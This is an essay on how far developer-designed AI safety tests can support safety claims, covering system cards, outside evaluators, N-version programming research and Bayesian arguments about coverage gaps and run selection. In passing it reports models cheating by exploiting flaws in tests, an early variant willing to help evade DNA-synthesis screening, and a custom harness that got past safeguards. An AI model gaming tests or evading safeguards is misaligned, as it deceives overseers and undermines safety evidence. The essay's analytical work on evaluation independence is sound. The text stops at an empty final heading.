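# Developer-built test environments and the independence of safety evidence

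## Safety claims, test environments and who builds them

AI developers test their systems before release and publish some of the results as evidence that the systems are safe. They usually design many of those tests themselves. This is true of companies that make large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and it has been true of companies that put self-driving cars on public roads. Regulators and customers often have little other evidence, so it matters how far a company's own tests can support claims about its product.

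OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a typical case. The company published a system card with it, a document describing a model's safety tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that in AI self-improvement, roughly the ability to do AI research, "Astra does not reach our High threshold". High is a danger level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for tracking capabilities that could lead to severe harm. One of the five tests supporting that conclusion consisted of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI chose the bugs, ran the model on them, scored the answers, set the threshold and wrote the summary.

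There is no sign of bad faith in this, and OpenAI does publish findings that are inconvenient for it. In the same card, it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High. Eleven weeks later it decided that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did meet the High threshold for self-improvement, according to system card passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But suppose an outside body had written its own test of research skill, without OpenAI's help, and GPT-6 Astra had fallen short on that too. How much stronger would that evidence be than OpenAI's own result?

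### What a test can support

A safety claim is a statement that a system will not cause a given harm under given conditions, offered as a reason to allow its use. "Astra does not reach our High threshold" becomes a safety claim only when someone adds that a model below the threshold cannot cause the harm in question, and that people may therefore use it without the safeguards High would require.

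An evaluation is a test or measurement that bears on a safety claim, and it supports the claim only if the test conditions match those in the claim. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reduces the check to three steps: establish what the developer claims, establish what the developer tested, and compare the two. One of its examples is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. A high score is decent evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence about specialised science in general, and it does little to establish "graduate-level reasoning", which is how some developers have described it.

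A further difficulty with safety claims is that the developer usually infers from a model's poor test score that it lacks the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that testers mostly cannot let a model attempt the real catastrophe, so they use proxy tasks. A poor score on a proxy is reassuring only if causing the harm requires skill at the proxy. In the case of the 41 bugs, a model might be mediocre at repairing old experiments but superb at thinking up new ones. OpenAI's other four tests measure some other relevant abilities, such as writing fast code for its own chips and speeding up the training of a small language model, though the company notes that success at the small training task does not show that a model can run training at frontier scale.

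### Seven decisions

Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual procedure in four steps: list the ways a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and take action if it can. In practice, those steps involve at least seven decisions: which harm to test, which tasks to use, which surroundings and tools to provide, how much elicitation to do, how to score, which runs to report, and what to conclude. Most of these decisions shape the test environment, meaning everything the system meets during a test, including the tasks, tools, scoring, and time or money allowed. Honest people can make each decision differently and get different results.

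A developer first chooses which harms to test for. OpenAI's framework puts biological and chemical threats in one category, which OpenAI judges mainly by biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. A model that is better than its predecessor at chemistry but not at biology could therefore get the same rating. Similarly, a self-driving car company that counts only collisions doesn't measure how often its cars block fire engines.

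Once the harm to test for is settled, whoever builds the test has to choose its tasks, and that choice can change the result. Two of OpenAI's biology tests measure whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure went wrong, each with a threshold at about the level of a strong human expert. Astra scored 41.36% on the test that uses published procedures, below the threshold of 54%. On the test that uses unpublished procedures from working scientists, it scored 48.44%, above the threshold of 36.4%. If OpenAI had built only the first test, its result for this skill would have been reassuring. The equivalent choice in testing self-driving cars is the route, because the same software fails at different rates on wide, dry suburban streets and in a wet city centre at dusk.

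The test environment can affect the result even when the task stays the same. OpenAI's experts set Astra to break into a widely used web browser, and it succeeded after 29 hours. They then found that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. Without that check, OpenAI would have reported a success against a weaker target than it intended, and a weaker model might have failed against the public version. Testing whether a car brakes for a dummy on an empty track simplifies the task in a similar way, because the car has nothing else to respond to.

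Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's strongest performance. Much of it goes into the harness, the software around a model that lets it carry out a task, such as prompts, tools, memory and retries. A capable model can fail a long task because its harness loses track of earlier work or because its budget is too small. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, in which a tenfold increase in budget raised performance by up to 59%. For this reason OpenAI describes its own capability results as a lower bound. A car company elicits too, for instance by spending a month mapping the test route in detail. To get a reassuring result, the car company is tempted to try too hard on the roads where the test will take place, whereas a developer testing a model for a dangerous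 skill is tempted to try too little.

Scoring can move a result across a threshold without any change in what the model did. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print, and a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and Astra had declined to answer many of the questions fully. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raises the score to 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, excludes refused questions in its own tests, which would give 38 out of 44 here, or about 86%. OpenAI used the 90% figure, the most cautious of the three. Similarly, when a safety driver grabs the wheel and a later simulation suggests that the car would have stopped in time, the company can count the event as a failure or a false alarm.

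The same set of attempts can produce different results depending on which runs testers leave out. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete alone, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had succeeded in some runs by exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those runs the estimate fell to about 6 hours, as OpenAI recounts in the playbook. Similarly, a car company has to decide whether its record should include miles on private tracks or miles with software it has since replaced.

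Finally, someone has to decide what the scores show about safety. To judge whether Astra could help an expert design a new pathogen, OpenAI had it predict how small changes affect a well-studied human protein, and set the threshold for concern at 0.60 on a scale where higher means more accurate. The company chose that number through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says that setting a threshold for the task is difficult. Astra's best score was 0.40, which would have counted as a warning if the threshold had been 0.40. Safety claims about self-driving cars also depend on the choice of threshold. American drivers go on the order of a hundred million miles between deaths, so a company whose cars have driven a million miles without killing anyone can't conclude from that record that they are safer than human drivers.

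Several of OpenAI's choices lean towards caution, such as counting refusals as successes. But when a developer makes all seven decisions, they all depend on the same people's understanding of the danger. This is a bigger problem than the risk that the developer will bias each decision in its own favour. If those people overlook a route to harm when they list the threats, they will not write tasks for it, and careful scoring cannot correct the omission.

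### How training and test material come to resemble each other

A language model starts as a large collection of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the numbers so the model gets better at predicting what comes next. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The developer tests versions of the model during training and the finished model before release.

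Reinforcement-learning tasks and test environments both need a prompt, a workspace, tools and a scoring rule. The same engineers may build both, reusing code and relying on the same idea of what an attack or a good answer looks like. Public test questions can also turn up in the web text used for training. A developer that sees a poor score will reasonably train on more tasks of that kind before testing again, which improves the model but makes the next score harder to interpret.

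OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to one kind of attack with a method close to the one used in training, but tried to avoid that similarity when testing another kind. The company trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that tries to slip malicious instructions past a model, and then measured its resistance with evaluations also called GPT-Red. Astra's defences succeeded 99.79% of the time against instructions hidden in outside material such as web pages, up from 96.23%. This result is encouraging for attacks in GPT-Red's style, but a reader cannot tell from the number alone how far it extends to others. OpenAI also tested Astra on prompts that try to talk the model into giving dangerous help, and took half of them from an attacker it had kept out of training. Success against those prompts is better evidence, although OpenAI still chose the attacker.

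When a test resembles a model's training, it makes the model look safer than it is if the test measures good behaviour, but it can make the model look more dangerous if the test measures dangerous skill. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, and OpenAI suspects that the score is too high because the model had seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that to get in.

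### Building, running and publishing

The word "independent" is often used without specifying whether it refers to who built the test, who ran it or who published the result. Different organizations can do each of these for a single score. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran its own software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote its own account of the results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers tests that SecureBio ran itself. Irregular, a security firm, tested GPT-6 Astra with its own hacking challenges, but OpenAI included a summary of the results in the system card. The table compares these with two tests that OpenAI ran.

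| Test | Built by | Run by | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research bugs, GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Virology questions, GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Atomic Challenges (hacking), GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Irregular | OpenAI, in summary |
| Software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | METR | METR, after OpenAI's approval |
| Biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | SecureBio | SecureBio |

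In 2026, OpenAI runs most of the tests behind its threshold decisions for frontier models and publishes the results in its own system cards. It builds some of these tests itself, including some based on other people's data, and also uses public benchmarks and outsiders' question sets. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a new internal evaluation that draws on 21 unpublished experimental results supplied by seven academics. OpenAI decided how to use those results. The mix of internal and outside tests also varies by model. OpenAI's self-improvement section for GPT-5.6 Sol included an outside test by METR, while the same section for GPT-6 Astra included no outside test.

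Outside testers still depend on the developer. OpenAI gives them guidance on elicitation and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This probably makes under-elicitation less likely, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over the harness. METR found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not consider its measurement robust. It still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, and OpenAI reports that METR drew on other test results and incident reports that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's communications and legal team then had to approve METR's post, because METR had received sensitive information under a non-disclosure agreement.

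SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests what an outside test can add. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's external biological filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests in SecureBio's test of evading DNA-synthesis screening, though earlier models had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the gap was in only one layer of protection. OpenAI closed it before the public release on 17 November.

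## What it means for a test to be independent

An outside tester may be freer than the developer to look for bad news and report it, or may make different mistakes. Either can help it catch a problem that the developer missed. The freedom comes from organisational independence, which means that the tester does not depend on the developer's money, management or editorial control. Error independence means that a mistake in one test does not make the same mistake more likely in another. People use the word "independent" for both, although a test can have either without the other.

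### Freedom from the developer

Software engineers defined organisational independence long before chatbots, because they needed to trust the software in spacecraft and submarines. In what they call independent verification and validation, people other than the developers check that the software meets its specification and does what its users need. IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, divides this independence into financial, managerial and technical parts in the 2004 edition of its standard 1012 (IEEE, 2005).

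Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the testers' budget, so the developer can't cut it when a deadline approaches. Managerial independence means that the testers belong to a separate organisation and decide what to test, how and when to test it, and which problems to pursue. Technical independence means that the testers did not help develop the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools, or check any shared tool for faults that could hide errors in the software. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) includes the same three parts. It also requires the independent team to run its own tests of every software requirement connected with a hazard, rather than only read the developer's results.

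IEEE treats control over findings as part of management. The testers report to the developers and to the managers of the whole programme at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first. For AI, it makes sense to count control over findings as a fourth part of independence. A spacecraft programme's managers receive the findings automatically, but regulators and the public may learn only what an AI tester is free to publish. METR, for instance, needed OpenAI's approval to post its account of GPT-5.6 Sol.

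A tester can have some of these freedoms and lack others. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that reported to the centre's director rather than to the Shuttle programme. The office was managerially independent but not financially independent, because part of its money came from the programme.

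The tester doesn't have to work for a different institution either. The US Navy had one of its laboratories write software for the Trident submarine and another, with separate management and funding, check it. NASA has its own facility for checking software, and according to *SWE-141*, a page in NASA's software handbook, the project under review neither funds nor manages the work. An AI company could copy some of this by giving a safety team its own budget and having it report directly to the board. But the Navy and NASA wanted working software for their own use. The National Research Council warns that a separate team inside a company that sells the product remains subject to "the pressures of corporate profit and expediency".

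### First, second and third parties

AI policy uses simpler terms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, distinguishes first-party testing by the developer, second-party testing by its contractors, and third-party testing. It calls for third parties to be free of "commercial and contractual entanglement" with AI developers. An evaluator paid by the developer is therefore a second party, even if nobody at the developer sees its test questions.

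Few tests of unreleased models can fully meet the third-party standard, because developers attach conditions to access. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was not third-party testing on a strict reading, because METR had a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers share non-public information with assessors, they typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. An evaluator with no contract can usually test only what any customer can use. The terms of access are therefore more informative than the label "third-party" alone. Bommasani and colleagues ask whether the developer paid the evaluator, whether it limited what the evaluator may disclose, and how much time and access it gave.

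The California report lists three strengths of third-party testing: independence, the large number of people willing to take part, and the diversity of those people, which helps to uncover blind spots. The argument for diversity is about error, and it would apply to a varied group on the developer's payroll but not to an outside group that thinks exactly as the developer does.

### Failures that coincide

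In probability theory, two events are independent if learning that one happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. Engineers relied on this rule for N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification. The programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. If the teams' mistakes are independent, a majority of the programs will almost never be wrong at once. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on the wings of its A310, with a backup procedure for when their outputs differed.

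In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, a specification for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read radar data, check it against 15 conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other. They produced 27 programs, nine in Virginia and 18 in Irvine.

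Each student got 15 sample inputs and their correct outputs for debugging. A finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers drew a different 200 for each program so that a common set would not filter out the same faults from every program. They ran every accepted program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a reference program, which had already undergone several million tests in an earlier study. Any discrepancy or crash counted as a failure.

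Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such inputs. The gap is around 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence.

Some pairs of programs were far more closely linked than that average suggests. One Virginia program failed 323 times. An Irvine program, written by a stranger at the other end of the country, failed 936 times, including on all 323 tests that the Virginia program failed. If their failures were independent, we would expect 0.3 shared failures. A different Irvine program failed 260 times but never on the same test as a Virginia program, which is roughly what we would expect from independence. The programs in both comparisons had separate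 authors, so separate authorship is not enough to predict whether two programs will fail together.

Voting still helped. According to figures the researchers published later, a single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed about 40 times. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed about once.

About half of the 45 faults the researchers found appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by measuring the angle at one of the points. If the points are on a line, the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer remembered only one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for such faults. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, or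 that common mistakes are the ones most likely to survive debugging. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

### The objections

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph attacked the study as a classroom exercise with a casual development process, too little testing, and a problem too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment, in which teams wrote six programs in six languages, they had found very few identical faults. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults in the Virginia and Irvine programs before acceptance.

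Nearly five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests were an entry check given after the students' own testing. Knight and Leveson's specification was short because it let the programmers choose the algorithm, whereas the 64-page specification for the six-language experiment prescribed algorithms in detail, which leaves less room for diversity. The UCLA team had also counted identical faults rather than coincident failures. In the Virginia and Irvine programs, seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the code, made programs fail on the same inputs.

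Joseph also objected to counting a vote as failed whenever most programs were wrong, since programs that are wrong in different ways would not form a majority for any one wrong answer. The objection is fair for a system that can safely stop when its programs disagree, as on the A310. It is weaker for a system that has to produce an answer, and Knight and Leveson replied that a program that gives no output when it should has also failed.

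The best answer to the critics is a replication led by David Eckhardt of NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It used 20 programs written at four universities by a method closely related to UCLA's. Kelly, one of the critics, was a member of the group. After 921,000 simulated inputs, the group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

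Knight and Leveson acknowledge other limits: the programmers were students, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and the result concerns one application. They did not conclude that N-version programming never works. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli draw the lesson that nobody can simply assume that separately written programs fail independently. Anyone who wants to multiply the probabilities needs some further reason to think the mistakes are unrelated.

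### From programs to tests

Knight and Leveson studied programs, not tests of AI models, but they give a reason to expect the same problem in such tests. In a later experiment with eight programs, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind coincident failures. Knight and Leveson's explanation is that people who write tests are prone to the same mistakes as programmers, so a case that is easy to forget when writing the program is also easy to forget when writing the test. This is a conjecture, but a plausible one, and it applies to outside test writers as much as to inside ones.

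Two unconnected organisations can therefore have the same coverage gap, a dangerous failure that a test environment cannot reveal however often anyone runs the test. Suppose two nonprofits, with no ties to a developer or to each other, test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Both recruit academic virologists and write questions about published methods. If the danger is that the model can coach a beginner through the hands-on laboratory work, both will miss it. Now suppose one team at a developer writes such questions while another watches beginners attempt harmless laboratory procedures with the model's help. These tests have different gaps even though both teams work for the same developer.

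Organisational independence matters even when the tests are well chosen, because it protects the second team from pressure and stops the developer from suppressing what that team finds. Differences in method, tools and knowledge protect against shared mistakes. NASA reports that new analysis methods, tools and perspectives revealed serious problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well after they had entered service, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. NASA's testing programme has an interest in promoting its own value, but new methods are a plausible explanation for these discoveries. A second test adds less the more of the first test's gaps it shares.

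Technical independence involves both ideas. IEEE asks for separate tools and staff who weren't involved in development, because people close to a system overlook things. These measures make testers less likely to repeat the developers' mistakes, but the 27 programmers worked separately and still made some of the same mistakes as each other.

### An outside evaluator in the developer's harness

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI requested a Codex baseline as a "common floor", so evaluators can also use other harnesses. An evaluator that writes its own tasks but runs them only in Codex keeps its financial and managerial independence and its control over publication, since the choice of harness affects none of these. It loses some technical independence. It also loses some error independence, because if Codex handles a certain kind of long task badly, both the developer's tests and the evaluator's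 will understate the model's ability. The evaluator's mistakes in choosing tasks remain separate from the developer's.

OpenAI argues in its defence that a poor harness causes a worse error. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the harness kept the important parts of its earlier work during long runs. An outsider with a simpler harness would have missed some of that ability and reported a falsely reassuring score. The Codex command-line tool is also open source, so evaluators can inspect it and build on it. UK AISI used Codex to make a custom attack harness that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied.

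This defence holds as long as Codex is a floor. An evaluator can run its tasks in both Codex and its own harness, and take the higher score if the skill is dangerous. A large difference between the scores would also expose a weakness in one of the harnesses. If developers insisted that evaluators use only the developer's harness, evaluators would lose that check.

### A benchmark that the developer paid for

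FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems made by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It measures ability, not safety, but a safety test could be set up the same way. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions and owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI has the questions and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50. Epoch uses such a set to check whether a model does as well on problems whose answers its developer does not have.

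The timing made this look worse. Epoch introduced the benchmark in November 2024, but its contract prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's funding and access until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. A version of the FrontierMath paper with that date acknowledged OpenAI's support. By then, OpenAI had reported a FrontierMath score for o3. In January 2025, a forum user, bruce, noted in *bruce's shortform* that the held-out set was still not ready, so Epoch could not yet use it to verify the score.

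In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch replied that laboratories benefit from uncontaminated tests, that OpenAI fully supported having a held-out set, and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. One commenter told Epoch to get the agreement in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. OpenAI staff said the company had neither trained on the problems nor used them to guide o3's development.

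The test was not financially independent of OpenAI, and for a time Epoch was not free to tell readers this. It remained largely independent in a technical sense because Epoch and its mathematicians wrote the problems, and their mistakes about what makes a problem hard need not match OpenAI's. However, OpenAI's access meant that the test could influence the model, and for most of the questions the only safeguard against this was OpenAI's word.

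The best defence of this arrangement is that hard, original problems are expensive to produce and someone has to fund them. Epoch approached several possible funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI. A held-out set also removes some of the need for trust, because it can show whether a model does better on the questions OpenAI had seen, but 50 questions can reveal only a large difference. If a model's true success rate is 25%, chance alone gives its score on 50 questions a standard error of about six percentage points, so a modest advantage could easily go unnoticed.

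Keeping a developer's funding of a test secret is harder to defend than the funding itself. Bommasani and colleagues cite the o3 episode as a reason to settle norms for disclosing how outside tests come about. By August 2026, Our World in Data told readers of its FrontierMath chart that OpenAI, whose models the chart includes, had funded the benchmark. That disclosure lets readers discount the result, which they had no chance to do in November 2024.

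### The developer's model as grader

Many tests ask for long written answers, which testers can have a language model mark. Suppose an outside evaluator writes the questions, runs the test and publishes the results, but uses the developer's model to grade the answers. The evaluator can still be organisationally independent except in its tools. Error independence suffers more, because the grader and the tested model may have been trained on much of the same text and may therefore make the same mistakes. If the tested model gives harmful advice that both models would classify as safe, the grader will pass it.

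Knight and Leveson discuss a close parallel, in which some engineers proposed to save money on testing by running two programs on huge numbers of inputs and assuming that the output was correct whenever the programs agreed. That works only if the programs seldom make the same mistake. If used on the Virginia program that failed 323 times and its Irvine counterpart, this procedure could have missed failures whenever both gave the same wrong output.

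A model grader can mark thousands of answers quickly and by one standard, which people struggle to do. Marking with a good answer key is also easier than answering, so a model may correctly grade a question it would have got wrong. An evaluator can treat the grader as IEEE treats any shared tool and check it before relying on it, for instance by having experts mark a sample without seeing the model's grades. Switching to another company's model may help, but two companies can train on the same text. The problem does not arise in some tests. FrontierMath, for example, asks for a final answer as computer code, which is either right or wrong.

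### Evaluators who come from the developer

People who know how to test frontier models often learned how by building them. If a developer lends employees to an outside evaluator and keeps paying them, their financial and managerial independence are both in doubt. Former employees are in a better position because they answer to a new employer, which may control its own budget and publications, but they may still own shares in the developer or hope to return. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring evaluators to disclose financial relationships and imposing cooling-off periods on people who move between industry and auditing in either direction.

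A cooling-off period does little for error independence, because a former employee still has the developer's idea of what a dangerous model looks like. The National Research Council similarly argued that separate testing teams inside one company are prone to errors of omission because they share the developers' environment and culture. Such teams may fail to test for things the developers left out of the design.

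The argument for using insiders is that testers who don't know a system also miss things. The Council wanted teams to include people who know the system or can learn it quickly, and IEEE lists access to such people as the benefit of testing inside the company. The US Air Force told the Council that the further its testers were from the developers, the longer their findings took to arrive. Someone who has trained similar language models will know which harness works, how much budget a task needs, and when a poor score looks suspicious. A sensible evaluator might therefore use former insiders mainly for elicitation and have people with other backgrounds list the harms to test for.

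## How much a passed test proves when the developer designed it

A passed test is evidence of safety to the extent that an unsafe system would probably have failed it. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable a result is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a safe system always passes a test and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time. A pass is then ten times as probable from a safe system, so its likelihood ratio is 10. A "pass" can be any result a developer offers as reassuring, including a low score on a test of dangerous skills.

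A reader's belief after the test should also depend on their prior, the probability they gave the safety claim beforehand. Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is ten in this example. Someone who thought the system 50% likely to be safe had odds of 1 to 1, which become 10 to 1 after a pass, or 91%. Someone who began at 10% had odds of 1 to 9 and ends at 10 to 9, or 53%. They still disagree about how likely the system is to be safe, but they can agree that the pass multiplies the odds by ten.

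In this example, a failed test proves that the system is unsafe, because safe systems never fail. Real tests give false alarms. If safe systems passed only 80% of the time, a pass would have a ratio of 8. After a fail, the person who began at 50% should still put the chance that the system was safe at 18%. Leaving out false alarms keeps the arithmetic simple but slightly overstates how much the test proves.

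### Failures the environment cannot show

The 10% is the chance that an unsafe system passes by luck a test it could have failed. Repeating the test makes a lucky result less likely. If each run is an independent chance to catch the failure, an unsafe system passes twice only 1% of the time, so two passes have a likelihood ratio of 100.

Repetition does nothing about a coverage gap, because a failure that the environment cannot reveal stays hidden on every run. Let m be the probability that an unsafe system's failure lies in the gap. With probability m the system passes every time, and with probability 1 − m it passes each run 10% of the time. After n passes the likelihood ratio is

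1 / (m + (1 − m) × 0.1ⁿ)

If m is 0.4, one pass has a likelihood ratio of 2.17 and raises a prior of 50% to 68%. A second pass brings the ratio to 2.46 and the probability to 71%. Further passes add almost nothing, because the ratio can never exceed 1/m, which is 2.5, so the probability stays at about 71% however many more passes follow.

If someone builds a second environment that also has a 40% gap, and the two gaps are independent, an unsafe system passes one run in each 21% of the time (0.46 × 0.46). The ratio is then 4.73, and the probability for a reader who began at 50% is 83%. The table gives the results for other values of m, with this reader's probability in brackets.

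| Gap (m) | One pass | Two passes, same environment | Unlimited passes, same environment | One pass in each of two environments with independent gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (91%) | 100 (99%) | no limit | 100 (99%) |
| 0.1 | 5.26 (84%) | 9.17 (90%) | 10 (91%) | 27.7 (97%) |
| 0.4 | 2.17 (68%) | 2.46 (71%) | 2.5 (71%) | 4.73 (83%) |
| 0.7 | 1.37 (58%) | 1.42 (59%) | 1.43 (59%) | 1.88 (65%) |

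The second builder doesn't have to be as good as the first. If the first environment has a 40% gap and the second has an independent 80% gap, one pass in each gives a higher ratio (2.65) than unlimited passes in the first environment alone.

This advantage comes entirely from differences between the two environments' gaps. If both have identical 40% gaps, passing the second adds no more evidence than passing the first again. If the gaps never overlap, the ratio rises to 12.2 and the probability to 92%. Two teams at the same company could achieve this by deliberately covering each other's omissions. A new builder makes different gaps more likely but does not guarantee them, since Knight and Leveson's programmers made some of the same mistakes even though they worked independently.

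This gives a rough estimate of how much an outside test of GPT-6 Astra's research skill would have added to OpenAI's own test. With 40% gaps, OpenAI's result raises a reader's confidence from 50% to 68%. A similar outside result adds about three percentage points if the two tests have identical gaps and about 14 if their gaps are independent. The 40% is assumed, not measured from a real test. Testers can estimate the gap by planting known flaws in a model and counting how many their environment reveals, but this covers only flaws somebody has already thought of.

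### Showing the best run

A developer can weaken the evidence further by choosing which runs to publish. Suppose the test has no coverage gap, but the developer runs it five times and publishes only the best result. An unsafe system passes at least one of the five runs 41% of the time, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 10 to 2.44. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the system is safe should move to 71% if they know how the developer picked the run, but will move to 91% if they think it was the only run. With 20 runs, an unsafe system passes at least once 88% of the time, so a published pass provides almost no evidence of safety.

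Selection and coverage gaps together weaken the evidence more than either does alone. With a 40% coverage gap and only the best of five runs reported, the likelihood ratio is 1.55, so a reader who was 50% confident that the system is safe should become only 61% confident after seeing it pass.

Testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that passes is different from testing one version several times and choosing the best run. If each version were safe or unsafe independently of the others, and each took the test once, a pass would keep its ratio of 10 however many other versions failed. But versions of one model share most of their training, so they probably share many flaws. If they are either all safe or all unsafe, a pass by one of them is no better evidence of safety than the best of several runs by a single version.

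### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

A dispute over this kind of selection broke out in April 2025 over Chatbot Arena, although it concerned popularity, not safety. Visitors to the website put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its operators turn the votes into a score for each model. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

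*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and then published the score of only one. The researchers sampled the site's contests from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They found 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before Meta released Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. As they acknowledge, most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

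Even if all the versions are equally good, the best score among them will tend to be too high, because scores depend partly on which visitors happen to vote. Singh and colleagues approximate the expected gain from choosing the best of N equally good versions as σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard error of one score. After 3,000 votes σ is about 6.3 points, so the approximate gain from 50 versions is 17.7 points. This is a little high, since the expected maximum of 50 normally distributed scores is about 2.25 standard errors above their mean, or 14 points.

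Choosing among versions yields a larger gain when the versions differ in quality. The paper's figures for this gain are inconsistent. A summary gives about 100 points from ten versions, but the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from 20 versions.

The researchers also tried it on the live site, entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

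LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 100-point figure came from an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. They estimated about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new visitors vote. They pointed out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals. They also denied favouring large companies, saying that a policy published in March 2024 let any developer test as many versions as the site had room for.

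The two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than it seems. The operators' figure of 11 points is close to the 14 to 18 points that the researchers' model gives for equally good versions. The larger figures include real differences in quality, and LMArena is right that a version voters truly prefer deserves a higher score. It is also right about confidence intervals, but that doesn't answer the complaint. The gap between the identical copies was noise, and a company benefits from such noise if it can discard the lower score.

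LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. This is a good remedy for noise, because the new votes weren't used to choose the version. A developer that picks a version by its safety score could similarly rerun the test on that version and publish the result, whatever it is. The rerun would remove the benefit of luck, but it wouldn't reveal failures that the test doesn't cover.

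### Choosing the test

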